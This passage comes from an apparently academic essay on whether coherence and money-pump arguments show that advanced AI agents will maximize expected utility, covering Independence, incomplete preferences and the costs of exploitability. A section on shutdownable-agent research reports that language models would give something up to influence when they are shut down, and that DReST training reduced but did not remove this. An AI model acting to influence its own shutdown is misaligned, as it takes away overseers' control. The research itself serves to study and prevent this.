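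Another reply is that past risks fade, as the effect of lunch does by the next day. But if the agent comes to count the 1/3 risk as less than 1/4, it switches to A, and the inconsistency that Machina wanted to remove comes back.

The problem may be less serious for artificial agents than for people. The start of a training episode is a fairly natural place to begin counting the risks an agent has already run, especially if training includes past reward in the state.

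### Whether gambles matter in themselves

Johanna Thoma raises a deeper objection in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018). An agent may care about gambles in themselves, or care only about outcomes and treat gambles as means to them. Thoma argues that Hammond's case for Independence fails on either view, but the view that seems to be Machina's has a serious drawback.

Suppose an agent, Frieda, has Allais preferences and cares about gambles in themselves. If the gambles that matter are the ones still open to her, she should take the sure million at the later node, even though this abandons the plan she preferred. If the gambles that matter are the ones open at the start, she should carry out the plan and ignore her preference between the remaining options. Thoma attributes something like this second standard to Machina and finds it intuitively implausible. Neither standard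 supports both of the requirements Hammond combines, so his proof gives Frieda no reason to change her preferences.

A drawback is that the same freedom also allows much stranger preferences. *State-wise dominance* is the principle that an agent should prefer one option to another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Nearly everyone accepts it, including most critics of expected utility. But an agent might value certainty so highly, for its own sake, that it would take a sure $10 over a coin toss between $11 and $12. Someone who flips a coin to decide which of two friends gets some candy might refuse to add free extra candy for one of them, because that would make their chances unequal. If these attitudes are among the agent's ends, nobody can criticize them as a poor way of pursuing its ends. Thoma has a related worry about Bradley and Stefánsson's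 view, which is that once a chance is valuable in itself, nothing guarantees that a bigger chance is better.

If only outcomes matter, state-wise dominance holds, and paying for a lock is a mistake because it costs money in every state. But an agent's attitudes to outcomes often don't settle which gamble it should choose. Thoma's Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies, has to decide whether to give up 40 of them for a coin toss that could win 100, and either choice seems reasonable. If Frieda is equally free to choose either option, she can take the gamble at the later node even though she would rather have the sure million. She then avoids the loss without changing her preferences to satisfy Independence.

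On this view, the lock-in agent may still take B, but the risk it survived is no longer its reason for doing so. Someone who wants to keep Machina's reason could hold that gambles matter in themselves and add state-wise dominance as a separate assumption. The lock-in agent satisfies dominance, since its valuation always rises with a bigger prize or a better chance. But Machina's defender can't derive that assumption from the idea that agents should pursue their ends well. This makes history-dependent choice harder to justify, but it gives no reason to expect that agents who choose this way will violate dominance.

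### A weaker form of separability

Gul and Lantto asked how much of separability can be kept in light of Machina's criticism. If a past risk matters because the agent is worse or better off for having run it, it shouldn't matter when the agent is neither. Their condition, weak consequentialism, applies only at nodes where every remaining option was available at the start and at least one was among the best then. It requires the agent to still find that option acceptable. The agent can't be disappointed or elated at such a node, because it still has one of the best original options and has gained no new ones.

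The mother violates even weak consequentialism. A fair flip was her best option at the start, and she could still flip again after the coin has landed, so the condition makes another flip acceptable, but she rejects it. The lock-in agent satisfies the condition. The sure million and the half chance of $3 million are both better than anything it could have arranged before the chance event, so the condition doesn't apply at the choice node and the agent may take B.

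Under the same assumptions as in their commuter result, Gul and Lantto prove that weak consequentialism is also equivalent to betweenness. More surprisingly, both are equivalent to a third condition, that in any one tree the agent behaves exactly as if it were maximizing expected utility, though its utility function can change from tree to tree.

The lock-in agent's utility function has a reference point, and each dollar below that point counts three times as much as a dollar above it. In the lock-in tree, the reference point is about $429,000, the value of its best plan. At the choice node, in millions:

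- A: 1 − 0.429 = 0.571
- B: (0.5 × 2.571) − (0.5 × 3 × 0.429) = 0.643

When the agent faces A and B on their own, its best option is the sure million, so the reference point is $1 million:

- A: 1 − 1 = 0
- B: (0.5 × 2) − (0.5 × 3 × 1) = −0.5

Machina's chooser picks B when the choice comes within the tree and A when the same choice is offered on its own. An observer who saw only one of these situations would take it for an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

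An agent like this doesn't need to know its reference point in advance. Gul and Lantto describe a procedure that starts with a guess halfway between the worst and best possible prizes, discards the options the guess rules out, and halves the remaining range each round. With prizes from $0 to $3 million, ten rounds leave only options whose value to the agent is within about $3,000 of the best.

### Whether the conditions really conflict

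Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, argues that agents who are unsure of the odds can depart from expected utility without giving up either dynamic consistency or separability.

An investor is considering a company that is testing its only drug. She knows there is a 1/3 chance that the drug's performance will be regular. Otherwise it will be good or bad, with unknown odds. She would rather win $10 million if it is regular than if it is good, because she knows the odds of "regular". She would also rather win the money if it is "good or bad" than if it is "regular or bad", because she knows that "good or bad" has a 2/3 chance.

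Suppose the company will announce whether the performance was bad. If it wasn't bad, each pair of bets becomes the same choice between "regular" and "good". Separability requires her to choose the same way in both cases, so she can't also satisfy dynamic consistency, which requires her to choose "regular" in one and "good" in the other, as she preferred at the start.

Hill objects that this assumes the investor expects to learn exactly whether the performance was bad. She might think the company could also announce nothing, and she would have to plan for that as well. She could then favor the bet on "regular or bad" if she heard that the performance wasn't bad, and the bet on "good or bad" if she heard nothing. Her initial preference for "good or bad" matches the second of these preferences but not the first, so dynamic consistency doesn't rule it out. Hill proves that whenever an agent thinks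 there is more than one thing it might learn, it can satisfy both conditions without maximizing expected utility.

If the investor is certain that she will learn only whether the performance was bad, Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires her initial beliefs to fit together branch by branch, in a way that rules out her original pair of preferences. Hill infers that a dynamically consistent investor with those preferences can't believe she is facing that tree. This seems to move the conflict more than remove it, because an investor who knew exactly which information the company would announce, and still had both preferences, would have to violate one of the conditions.

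Hill can use the same approach to answer the charge that agents like the investor pay to avoid free information. Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether the performance was regular, and someone offers to tell her whether it was bad. If she would learn both, she never has a reason to refuse. She might refuse if the new report would replace the one she was expecting, but then the information isn't free.

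Bradley and Stefánsson draw on Hill to argue that someone who will learn about the odds before betting faces a different problem from someone who must bet now. In such cases, they would rather give up reduction, the assumption that a plan is worth the same as a single gamble with the same results. Their argument doesn't help the lock-in agent, which knows the odds at every chance node and can learn only whether it gets to choose.

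## Agents with incomplete preferences

The choosers so far can rank every pair of gambles, even if they rank some of them in unusual ways. Kay can't rank every pair, because she has a preferential gap between her painting course and her beach vacation, whether the vacation lasts six days or seven. No single utility function represents her preferences, because such a function would have to give the painting course the same number as both vacations, yet give the seven-day vacation a higher number than the six-day one.

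If an agent like Kay can avoid dominated strategies, the first premise of the AI argument is false, because she isn't exploitable even though she can't be represented as maximizing expected utility.

### The single-souring pump and the Caprice Rule

Suppose Kay has a booking for seven days at the beach. A travel agent offers to swap it for the painting course. If she accepts, the agent will then offer to swap the course for six days at the beach. Kay knows about both offers from the start.

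She has no preference between seven days at the beach and the course, so she may accept the first offer. She also has no preference between the course and six days at the beach, so she may accept the second. If she accepts both, she has lost a day at the beach and gained nothing.

The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this kind in 1997. It is usually called the single-souring pump, because the last option is a slightly worse, or soured, version of the first. It is *non-forcing*, unlike the pumps against the academic with circular preferences. Kay's preferences permit the loss but don't require it, because she could refuse either offer without acting against any of them.

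Thornley's Caprice Rule uses that freedom. An agent that follows it never chooses an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Kay may still swap her seven days at the beach for the painting course. She must then refuse to swap the course for six days at the beach, because she likes six days less than the seven she turned down. She keeps the course, which she likes no less than six days.

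Thornley shows that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming, and can reason backward. Suppose the agent can take X now or move on to a choice between Y and Z.

1. The agent moves on only if it likes at least one of Y and Z no less than X.
2. Suppose it likes Y less than X. The rule then forbids Y, so it has to take Z.
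3. This goes against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z.
4. But it would then prefer X to Y and Y to Z, and so X to Z. Both later options would be worse than X, and it would not have moved on.

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule violates separability. If someone offers Kay the painting course or six days at the beach, she may take either, but if she has just turned down seven days at the beach, she may take only the course. Her two options are the same in both cases, so what she may choose depends on an option she no longer has.

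### What the coherence theorems establish

Thornley proposed this policy in his 2023 post against coherence arguments. In the same post, he surveyed the theorems people cite for the first premise and found that none of them states it.

| Result | What it establishes | Why it doesn't give the premise |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Preferences have an expected utility representation if and only if they satisfy four axioms | It has no bearing on dominated strategies |
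| Savage's theorem and the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem | Similar results for agents whose probabilities aren't given in advance | The same |
| Dutch book arguments | An agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if its degrees of belief violate the probability axioms, or if it updates them in the wrong way | They restrict beliefs, not preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions have the structure of probabilities | The same |
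| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | It assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The complete class theorem comes closest, since it does concern dominated policies. But it takes for granted the axiom that Kay violates.

Thornley traces the mistake to Omohundro's 2007 talk. He argues that Omohundro overlooked Completeness and so assumed that an agent without circular preferences must rank all its options. For choices under risk, Omohundro used a simplified version of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green. Green assumed all the axioms except Independence and claimed only "a qualified bolstering" of Independence.

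Gustafsson's money pumps are meant to support the axioms, but Thornley points out that they are not theorems and rest on debatable assumptions. The pumps for the other three axioms assume Completeness, so the case for all four axioms depends heavily on whether the pump for Completeness works.

The survey seems right about what the theorems state. Defenders of the coherence argument can still say that the theorems matter when combined with money pumps. The pumps would give agents a reason to satisfy the axioms, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes an agent that does. This is a fair account of how many people use the theorems, but defenders who give it concede that their argument depends on the pumps to show why agents should satisfy the axioms.

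Dropping Completeness also doesn't leave an agent free to have any preferences it likes. Economists have proved representation theorems for agents that keep versions of the other axioms. In the simplest theorems, the agent has a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefers X to Y only when every function in the set ranks X above Y.

Others reply that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could easily build an equally capable agent with complete preferences, which would often be simpler. That may be true, but if the two agents are equally capable, vulnerability to exploitation can't be the reason training favors complete preferences. The case for them would have to rest on simplicity.

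A more worrying reply is that agents with gaps in their preferences avoid losses only by passing up gains. Suppose Kay starts with six days at the beach. The travel agent offers to swap them for the painting course, and will then offer to swap the course for seven days at the beach. If Kay accepts only swaps that she strictly prefers, she refuses the first and never gets the seventh day. The Caprice Rule doesn't help by itself, because she has not yet turned anything down when she makes her first choice. To get the seventh day, she has to compare whole plans.

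### Petersen's result

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) develops a choice rule that covers both cases. He calls an agent *invulnerable* if it is both *unexploitable* and *opportunistic*. An unexploitable agent's preferences never force it into a sure loss. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to.

Petersen's rule is Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each node, the agent does two things:

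- It sets aside every plan that it likes less than another available plan. If it is indifferent between a remaining plan and one it has set aside, it sets that one aside too.
- Among the plans that are left, it picks any that it did not, at an earlier node, like less than another of them.

The second step only breaks ties between plans that are acceptable now, so it never makes the agent act against its current preferences. But Petersen's agent also has to compare plans at the start. When Kay holds seven days, she rules out swapping twice because it is worse than refusing both swaps. When she holds six days, she rules out keeping them because that is worse than swapping twice. In both cases she may still end up with the painting course.

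Petersen proves results for several of the choice norms:

- A *naive chooser* that follows the rule is invulnerable when it knows the outcome of every choice. It is also invulnerable under uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterward.
- A *sophisticated chooser* that follows the rule is invulnerable even without that proviso.
- A *resolute chooser* is invulnerable almost by definition, since it picks an undominated plan at the start and carries it out.

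The sophisticated chooser needs an additional procedure because backward induction can't be used to predict what the agent will do at a node where it has no preference. Petersen adapts one from Rabinowicz that splits the problem into one case for each option the agent might take there, solves each case, and compares the solutions. He also shows that a sophisticated agent with incomplete preferences can still miss a sure gain if it uses this procedure without the step of considering earlier comparisons.

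The results assume finite decision trees and preferences that stay the same over time. Petersen doesn't require transitivity, only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle in which it likes each option at least as much as the next and strictly prefers at least one to the next. He also assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, and he represents its preferences by a set of functions, each of which gives an option's probability-weighted average value.

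Because of that last assumption, the result covers an agent that can't decide between several ways of averaging, but not one like the lock-in agent, which doesn't value gambles by their average at all. So although an agent can give up Completeness with little loss, this doesn't show that it could give up Independence with as little loss.

### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson has a stronger argument for Completeness than the single-souring pump. He adds a principle of precaution to compel a loss instead of just permitting one. Roughly, an agent should avoid getting to a later choice if that choice could leave it worse off and getting there couldn't leave it better off.

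In the single-souring pump, Kay follows this principle by refusing the first swap, because it leads to a choice between the course, which is no better than what she has, and six days at the beach, which is worse. She loses nothing by refusing. In the Precaution Money Pump, however, an agent with a gap in its preferences accepts a sure loss if it follows the same principle.

The lock-in agent also pays to avoid a later choice, but it knows that it would not choose as it now wants to, whereas an agent following the precaution principle guards against something it only might do. In Gustafsson's pump, the agent could keep its original option throughout, or switch to the other one and stay with it. Neither course would go against its preferences or leave it with something worse than it could have had. An agent that can count on itself to take one of these courses doesn't need the precaution.

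Gustafsson doubts that an agent that follows the Caprice Rule can count on itself to carry out its plan. In the terms of *Money-Pump Arguments*, such an agent is resolute in the conservative way, since it sticks to its plan unless it prefers to deviate. When Kay has to choose between the painting course and six days at the beach, she can no longer have seven days, and she doesn't prefer the course to six days. Taking the six days doesn't seem irrational, and if it isn't, a rational Kay can't be sure that she won't take them.

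Thornley argues that agents with preferential gaps have good reason to adopt the rule, because it keeps them out of every money pump for Completeness and never makes them change or override a preference. The usual objections to resolute choice therefore don't apply. The AI argument works only if advanced agents don't follow a policy like this one, which he doubts.

A trained agent could have this habit whether or not rationality requires it, but something has to produce the habit. An agent with preference gaps and no such habit is still vulnerable to the single-souring pump, and training won't necessarily produce a harmless policy just because one exists.

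### Whether a far-sighted agent would fill its gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell make a different case for complete preferences in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Wentworth had earlier argued that an unexploitable agent with gaps in its preferences can be seen as a committee of subagents, each of which maximizes its own utility function. The committee accepts a trade only if no member objects. The 2023 post builds on an objection from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that the members would fill these gaps by making contracts with each other.

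A small example shows why. Suppose a committee has two members, P and Q, and a coin toss will decide which of two trades it can make. If the coin lands heads, the trade is worth 10 to P and costs Q 1. If it lands tails, the trade is worth 10 to Q and costs P 1. With no contract, one member vetoes whichever trade comes up. The possible policies have these expected values before the toss:

| Policy | P | Q |
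|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only on heads | 5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | 5 |
| Accept both trades | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Both members gain by agreeing in advance to accept either trade. The committee then makes trades it previously had no preference about, and behaves as if it were maximizing the sum of the two utilities. With each such agreement, the committee looks more like an agent with a single utility function.

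One reply is that preference gaps don't have to come from a committee with vetoes. An agent that compares plans by Petersen's rule doesn't need a contract. Before the toss, it already prefers accepting both trades to refusing both, so it never adopts the policy of refusing both. Petersen adds that no contract could predictably make his agents better off by their own standards, because they are invulnerable.

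But this doesn't show that the agent still behaves as if it had gaps. It has to follow one of the other three policies, all of which it finds acceptable. If it accepts only on heads, it acts like an agent that counts P's utility at least ten times as heavily as Q's. Wentworth made this objection in a comment on Petersen's post. As he understood the rule, the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. He thought this made the gaps fill immediately rather than preventing them from filling.

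Petersen replied that a single choice doesn't reveal what else an agent would have been willing to choose. A hungry and thirsty mule may have a preferential gap between a bale of hay and a bucket of water. As it walks toward the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it could just as well have set out for the water, and might do so if it faced the same choice again.

Wentworth is right that a single utility function may predict the rest of a task the agent has already begun as well as a set of utility functions would. But the preferential gap still matters for predicting what the agent would do if it started afresh or if one option were slightly improved.

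In one situation, Petersen accepts that gaps in an agent's preferences can partly fill. Suppose Kay chooses a painting course over seven days at the beach, thinking the choice is final. Then someone unexpectedly offers her six days at the beach in exchange for the course. If she never takes anything worse than what she knew she could have had, she has to refuse, although she has no preference between the course and six days. Repeated surprises of this kind could settle many choices that her preferences leave open.

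Petersen proves that an agent with incomplete preferences will stay free to choose between some of the options it can't compare. Suppose its options fall into classes, so that it can compare any two options in the same class but no two in different classes. For Kay, one class might contain beach vacations and the other painting courses. If there are no chance events and her preferences are transitive, she will always be free to choose between the best vacation and the best course, however many new offers come up.

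These arguments leave open whether an agent's behavior would reveal a gap in its preferences, since the agent could resolve the gap the same way every time. If Kay always picked painting, nobody could tell from her behavior that she had no preference for it. The gap is visible only if the agent varies its choices, and one proposal for training AI agents rewards them for doing so.

### Rewarding agents for varying their choices

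In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes deliberately giving agents gaps in their preferences so that they won't resist shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but not between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens to an agent until it shuts down. In Petersen's terms, each length would be its own class. Such an agent would want to do its work well but wouldn't care how long it kept running.

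Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way to train such agents. They used gridworlds, small mazes that an agent moves through one square at a time. In the main one, the agent has four moves before the episode ends, unless it steps on a button that gives it four more. The maze has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The best coin the agent can reach in the short episode is worth 2, and the best in the long one is worth 3.

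An agent with a conventional reward, equal to the value of the coins, learns to press the button and collect the coin worth 3. The new reward is called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same maze many times, and it earns less for a length the more often it has already chosen that length. For a coin of value *c*, the reward in the *i*th run is

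λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1 (0.9 in the experiments). *N* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the length it is now choosing, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most the agent could collect at the chosen length.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in its first two runs. In the third run, the first factor is 0.9 if it chooses the long length again and about 1.11 if it switches to the short length. An agent that could remember earlier runs would alternate, but this one can't tell the runs apart. It therefore does best by picking each length with probability one half and then collecting as much as it can at that length. The paper proves that every policy that maximizes this reward does both.

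The researchers measured usefulness and neutrality. *Usefulness* is the average share the agent collects of the coin value available at its chosen length. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, a measure of how unpredictable that choice is. With two lengths, neutrality is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time.

They trained ten agents with each reward, for 131,072 runs per agent. The agents were very simple, with a table of action probabilities for each situation instead of a neural network. In the main maze, their average scores were:

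| Reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

A neutrality of 0.199 corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.995 to a nearly even split. The results were similar in eight other mazes. In one of these, many small moves together determined the length. The DReST agents didn't randomize evenly at each step, but their overall chance of choosing each length was still near one half.

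The method's results depend on λ and the number of runs in each series. If λ is too close to 1, or there are too few runs in each series, agents have little incentive to vary their choices. If λ is low and the series are very long, training becomes unstable and the agents collect fewer coins.

The agents learned to collect coins about as quickly with either reward, so Thornley and colleagues conclude that this method requires little extra training. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that proposals of this kind greatly reduce performance. The measure of usefulness misses part of this loss because it only compares the agent's performance with what it could have achieved in episodes of the same length. In the main maze, a perfect DReST agent would collect coins worth 2.5 on average instead of 3. In another maze, where the best coin in a long episode is worth only 1,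 it would average 2 instead of 3.

Thornley and colleagues chose the measure because an agent that always went for the most coins would have to prefer one length to the other. They also expect the loss to be smaller outside the mazes. In the real world, almost any action leaves some chance of both an early and a late shutdown, so an agent would rarely face a plain choice between lengths.

### A preferential gap or only stochastic choice

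Thornley and colleagues define preference by behavior. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each. By that definition, the DReST agents lack a preference between lengths. But an agent would also choose randomly if it were indifferent, or if it had a preference and often made mistakes.

The definition of lacking a preference is also broad. Another experiment dropped the division by *m* and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality remained above 0.5 as long as the first coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. A score of 0.5 corresponds to choosing one length about 89% of the time. The definition counts this as having no preference, though most people would say that someone who picks the larger prize 89% of the time prefers it.

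To tell a gap from indifference, we have to improve one of the options, as with Kay's seventh day. Thornley and colleagues make this argument by combining two mazes:

1. In the first maze, agents reliably choose a long trajectory with a coin worth 2 over a long trajectory with a coin worth 1.
2. In the same maze, they choose randomly between the long trajectory with the coin worth 2 and a short trajectory with a coin worth 1.
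3. In the second maze, they choose randomly between a long trajectory with a coin worth 1 and a short trajectory with a coin worth 1.

If a single agent did all of this, it couldn't be indifferent between the short trajectory and both of the long ones, since it prefers one long trajectory to the other, so it would have to have a gap. But the researchers trained separate agents for each maze, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. They expect an agent trained on several mazes to show it. The experiment directly demonstrates stochastic choice, but the gap is inferred from what different agents did.

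The inference is reasonable because dividing by *m* gives the best long trajectory and the best short one the same reward, whatever coins they contain. The agent therefore gets no training signal about how a coin at one length compares with a coin at another. A conventional reward does provide that signal, and the agents trained with it nearly always chose one length.

The mazes also don't test the Caprice Rule. The agents never get a chance to trade for something worse than an option they turned down earlier, so we don't know whether they would avoid doing so.

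A later paper, *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to testing a single agent. In it, neural networks and language models trained with DReST stayed useful and neutral in situations they hadn't seen in training. On the test mazes, DReST agents scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, depending on the training algorithm. If one agent reliably takes the better coin at a given length, and still varies the length whatever the coins are worth, indifference doesn't explain its behavior well.

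The language models also faced a new kind of choice, in which they could give something up to influence when they shut down. Thornley and colleagues had predicted that an agent with no preference between shutdown times wouldn't do this. They compare it to someone who likes every flavor on an ice cream shop's wheel equally well and wouldn't bribe the server to rig the spin. They prove that an agent that does make the sacrifice follows a dominated policy, because it could have shifted the odds without one by changing how often it picks each option when it can choose freely. They expect training to remove dominated policies. People have used this kind of reasoning to predict that agents will have complete preferences, but here it supports an agent with incomplete ones.

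The results partly confirmed the prediction. Cullen and colleagues found that DReST training reduced the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models, and afterward on 1% or fewer. But an agent that satisfied the theory would never pay. By the researchers' definition, a model that still pays 30% of the time has no preference between paying and not paying.

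## How much pressure exploitation puts on an agent

The AI argument's second premise, that sufficiently advanced agents won't be exploitable, could be false even if every money pump works. An agent might stay exploitable because nobody exploits it, or because removing the vulnerability would be worse than the losses it causes.

### Bales's three premises

The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, reconstructs the argument with three premises:

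1. *Exploitability.* For each of the four axioms, a money pump works against agents that violate it.
2. *Avoidance.* Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least roughly as capable as humans, will not be exploitable in this way.
3. *Informativeness.* Knowing that such systems act as if they maximize expected utility helps us predict what they will do.

He rejects all three. The argument from exploitability fails because nobody has found a money pump for Continuity. The closest thing is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and also a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk and so on. The agent gets something for its penny each time, though its preferences may be odd. The lack of a money pump hardly matters for choice norms, because an agent that violates only Continuity still satisfies Independence, so its later choices don't conflict with its plans.

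Informativeness fails because, as with redescribed outcomes, we can find a utility function to fit any behavior. If an agent pays three cents in total to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then the apple again, we can say that it wanted each item in turn. To avoid this, Bales allows only utility functions that an AGI could plausibly have. We need some such limit even to call an agent exploited, because otherwise we can say that this one got just what it wanted for its three cents.

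Avoidance is the premise that matters most here. Developers will work hard to make AGI competent, they will drop less capable systems, and AI will help to improve AI. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, these pressures should make systems less exploitable. Bales accepts this but thinks the drawbacks of complete immunity would probably outweigh the benefits. For example, exact expected utility maximization over a detailed model of the world is computationally intractable, and even a close approximation uses computing power.

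He also points to company boards. Companies are under heavy pressure to decide well, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then has circular preferences even though none of its members do. Boards presumably keep voting this way because the cycles rarely do them much harm, or because voting has other advantages.

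Language models may resemble these boards. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, had seven open-weight models compare pairs of items many times. When GPT-OSS 20B had to decide whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Random error around one ranking couldn't explain the models' inconsistencies. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted their choices better, as if different board members were answering. Ordinary training evidently doesn't remove all such cycles, though it probably didn't include anyone making trades to exploit them.

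### Exploitable in principle, exploited in practice

A money pump shows that an agent would lose something in one particular decision tree, but the agent's actual losses depend on how often it faces such trees. Bales points out that hypothetical exploitation does an agent no harm. To exploit an agent's preferences about a rare mineral, for example, someone would have to know those preferences, want to exploit them and have access to the mineral. Satisfying every axiom also gives an agent only limited protection against a determined adversary, because it can still lose money to fraud, threats or better-informed traders.

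Current models are exploitable in principle. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges, then calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the answers. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked for GPT-OSS-120B to about 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody can place these bets, so the figures measure inconsistency, not real losses.

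The models that could be exploited for smaller guaranteed profits also tended to forecast more accurately. Training that improves forecasts may therefore make models less exploitable even if nobody ever exploits them. Bales had suggested that intelligence might instead make agents more exploitable, because many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do.

Large, persistent inconsistencies also appear in six language models' estimates of what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*). An agent that relied on these estimates could make bad purchases even if no trader set out to exploit it.

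But an inconsistency can be large and do little harm. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's current predictions with the average of its expected predictions after seeing new data. Let *D* be the largest difference between the two in the probability of any event. Under the paper's betting rules, a bettor can be certain of winning at most *D*/(1 + *D*) of the model's wealth, which is just under 5% when *D* is 0.05. The inconsistency affects a decision only if it changes which option looks best, and it rarely does so when it is nearly the same for every option. When the choice does change, the loss depends mainly on how accurate the model is.

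### The size of the loss in the lock-in example

We can roughly estimate the pressure from the lock-in example. The sophisticated chooser pays $10,000 to lock in B, which a resolute chooser with the same valuation gets for free. If *q* now stands for the share of an agent's decisions that have this form, the sophisticated chooser loses an average of *q* × $10,000 per decision. That is $10 if one decision in a thousand has this form, and one cent if one in a million does.

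B pays $1 million on average in this tree. If the agent's other decisions involve similar sums, a loss of $10 per decision is a thousandth of one percent of the average payout. Better forecasts that raised that payout by a hundredth of one percent would be worth ten times as much. Bales similarly points to an opportunity cost, since developers could put the effort of satisfying the axioms into something else, such as a better understanding of the stock market.

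This estimate treats *q* and the fee as fixed, but a trader who discovered the flaw could offer the same tree repeatedly and charge more. The agent would pay up to about $28,600, and up to a hundred times that if the prizes were a hundred times as large, because its valuation is proportional to the prize. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) makes the same point about Dutch books, where multiplying all the stakes multiplies the guaranteed loss. If many copies of an agent had the same preferences, a trader who discovered the flaw in one could exploit them all.

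The trader would need a lot of money, since the agent pays for the lock only if it expects to be able to take a sure million later. Still, the pressure could be negligible for years and then become large once somebody looked for the flaw.

### Judging a change by the old preferences

The agent could stop paying by changing its preferences to satisfy Independence. But it would have to judge that change by its current preferences. The table shows how much it currently values four ways it could behave, in millions of dollars.

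| Behavior | In the lock-in tree | Offered only A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Remain a sophisticated chooser | 0.419 | 1 |
| Maximize expected money | 0.429 | 0.75 |
| Maximize the expected square root of money | 0.400 | 1 |
| Become resolute | 0.429 | 1 |

Except in ties, an expected utility maximizer must prefer the same option in both situations. If it prefers B, as it does when it maximizes expected money, it saves $10,000 in each lock-in tree. But by the agent's present valuation, it loses $250,000 each time it faces the simple choice between A and B. If the agent values each decision separately, this change is worthwhile only if lock-in trees are more than 25 times as common as the simple choice.

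If the agent changes to satisfy Independence and prefers A, as it would if it maximized the expected square root of money, it never pays for the lock. But it ends up with a prospect that its current preferences rank below paying the fee and getting B. This change costs about $18,600 in each lock-in tree and gains nothing elsewhere.

Becoming resolute has neither drawback, as long as the agent can keep to its plans. So in this example, exploitation gives the agent a better reason to change its choice norm than to become an expected utility maximizer. The figures depend on the example, and an agent that only slightly preferred A to B would lose much less by changing its mind.

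Bales describes a similar problem for an AGI that helps to train its successor. Suppose the AGI has the academic's circular preferences, which include preferring job 1 to job 3. To make the successor's preferences transitive, the AGI has to leave out or reverse at least one of its own. If it reverses the preference for job 1 over job 3, the successor will pay to swap job 1 for job 3, which the AGI regards as paying to be worse off. This assumes that the AGI cares which job the successor ends up with.

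AI Impacts, on a page written mainly by Katja Grace, raises a more basic doubt about whether exploitation would motivate an agent to change. An academic who has paid $60 to end up with their original job might conclude that their preferences are costing them money. But they approved of each $20 swap, so they might equally conclude that the $60 was well spent. Their preferences support both conclusions, so it isn't obvious that they have more reason to become consistent than to stay as they are.

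One reply is that the academic can compare the beginning with the end, and would rather have the job without losing $60. This comparison is decisive for an agent that evaluates whole plans, but an agent that evaluates each swap separately has no reason to give it priority. The lock-in agent doesn't have this problem, because its preferences aren't circular.

Developers could also make the change themselves. The AI Impacts page notes that they would mostly want the agent to share their preferences, and that it is less clear they would also change it for the sake of consistency. The page concludes that there is some pressure toward consistency, but it may often be too weak to matter.

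### Remembering past trades

An agent could keep its preferences and try to protect itself by remembering its trades. The simplest rule is to refuse any trade that would leave it with something it had before, but with less money.

With the larger version of Yudkowsky's device, this rule stops the naive chooser from making a second payment to switch back to A. The naive chooser therefore keeps B and does as well as the resolute chooser.

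In other trees, the same rule makes things worse. In the Upfront Money Pump, it stops the academic from paying $20 to keep job 1, so they end up with job 3, although they would rather have paid the $20. If the lock-in agent already holds a ticket for B, the rule stops it from paying to lock in B, and the agent later swaps B for A. The agent avoids the sure loss but gets 0.400 instead of 0.419.

An agent without preferential gaps could also adopt a stronger rule, the Caprice Rule, and refuse anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. In the Upfront Money Pump, an academic who has turned down job 1 with the $20 fee must then refuse job 3, which they like less than job 1 with the fee, and then job 2, which they like less than job 3. They keep job 1 for free, but only by refusing job 2, which they prefer to job 1.

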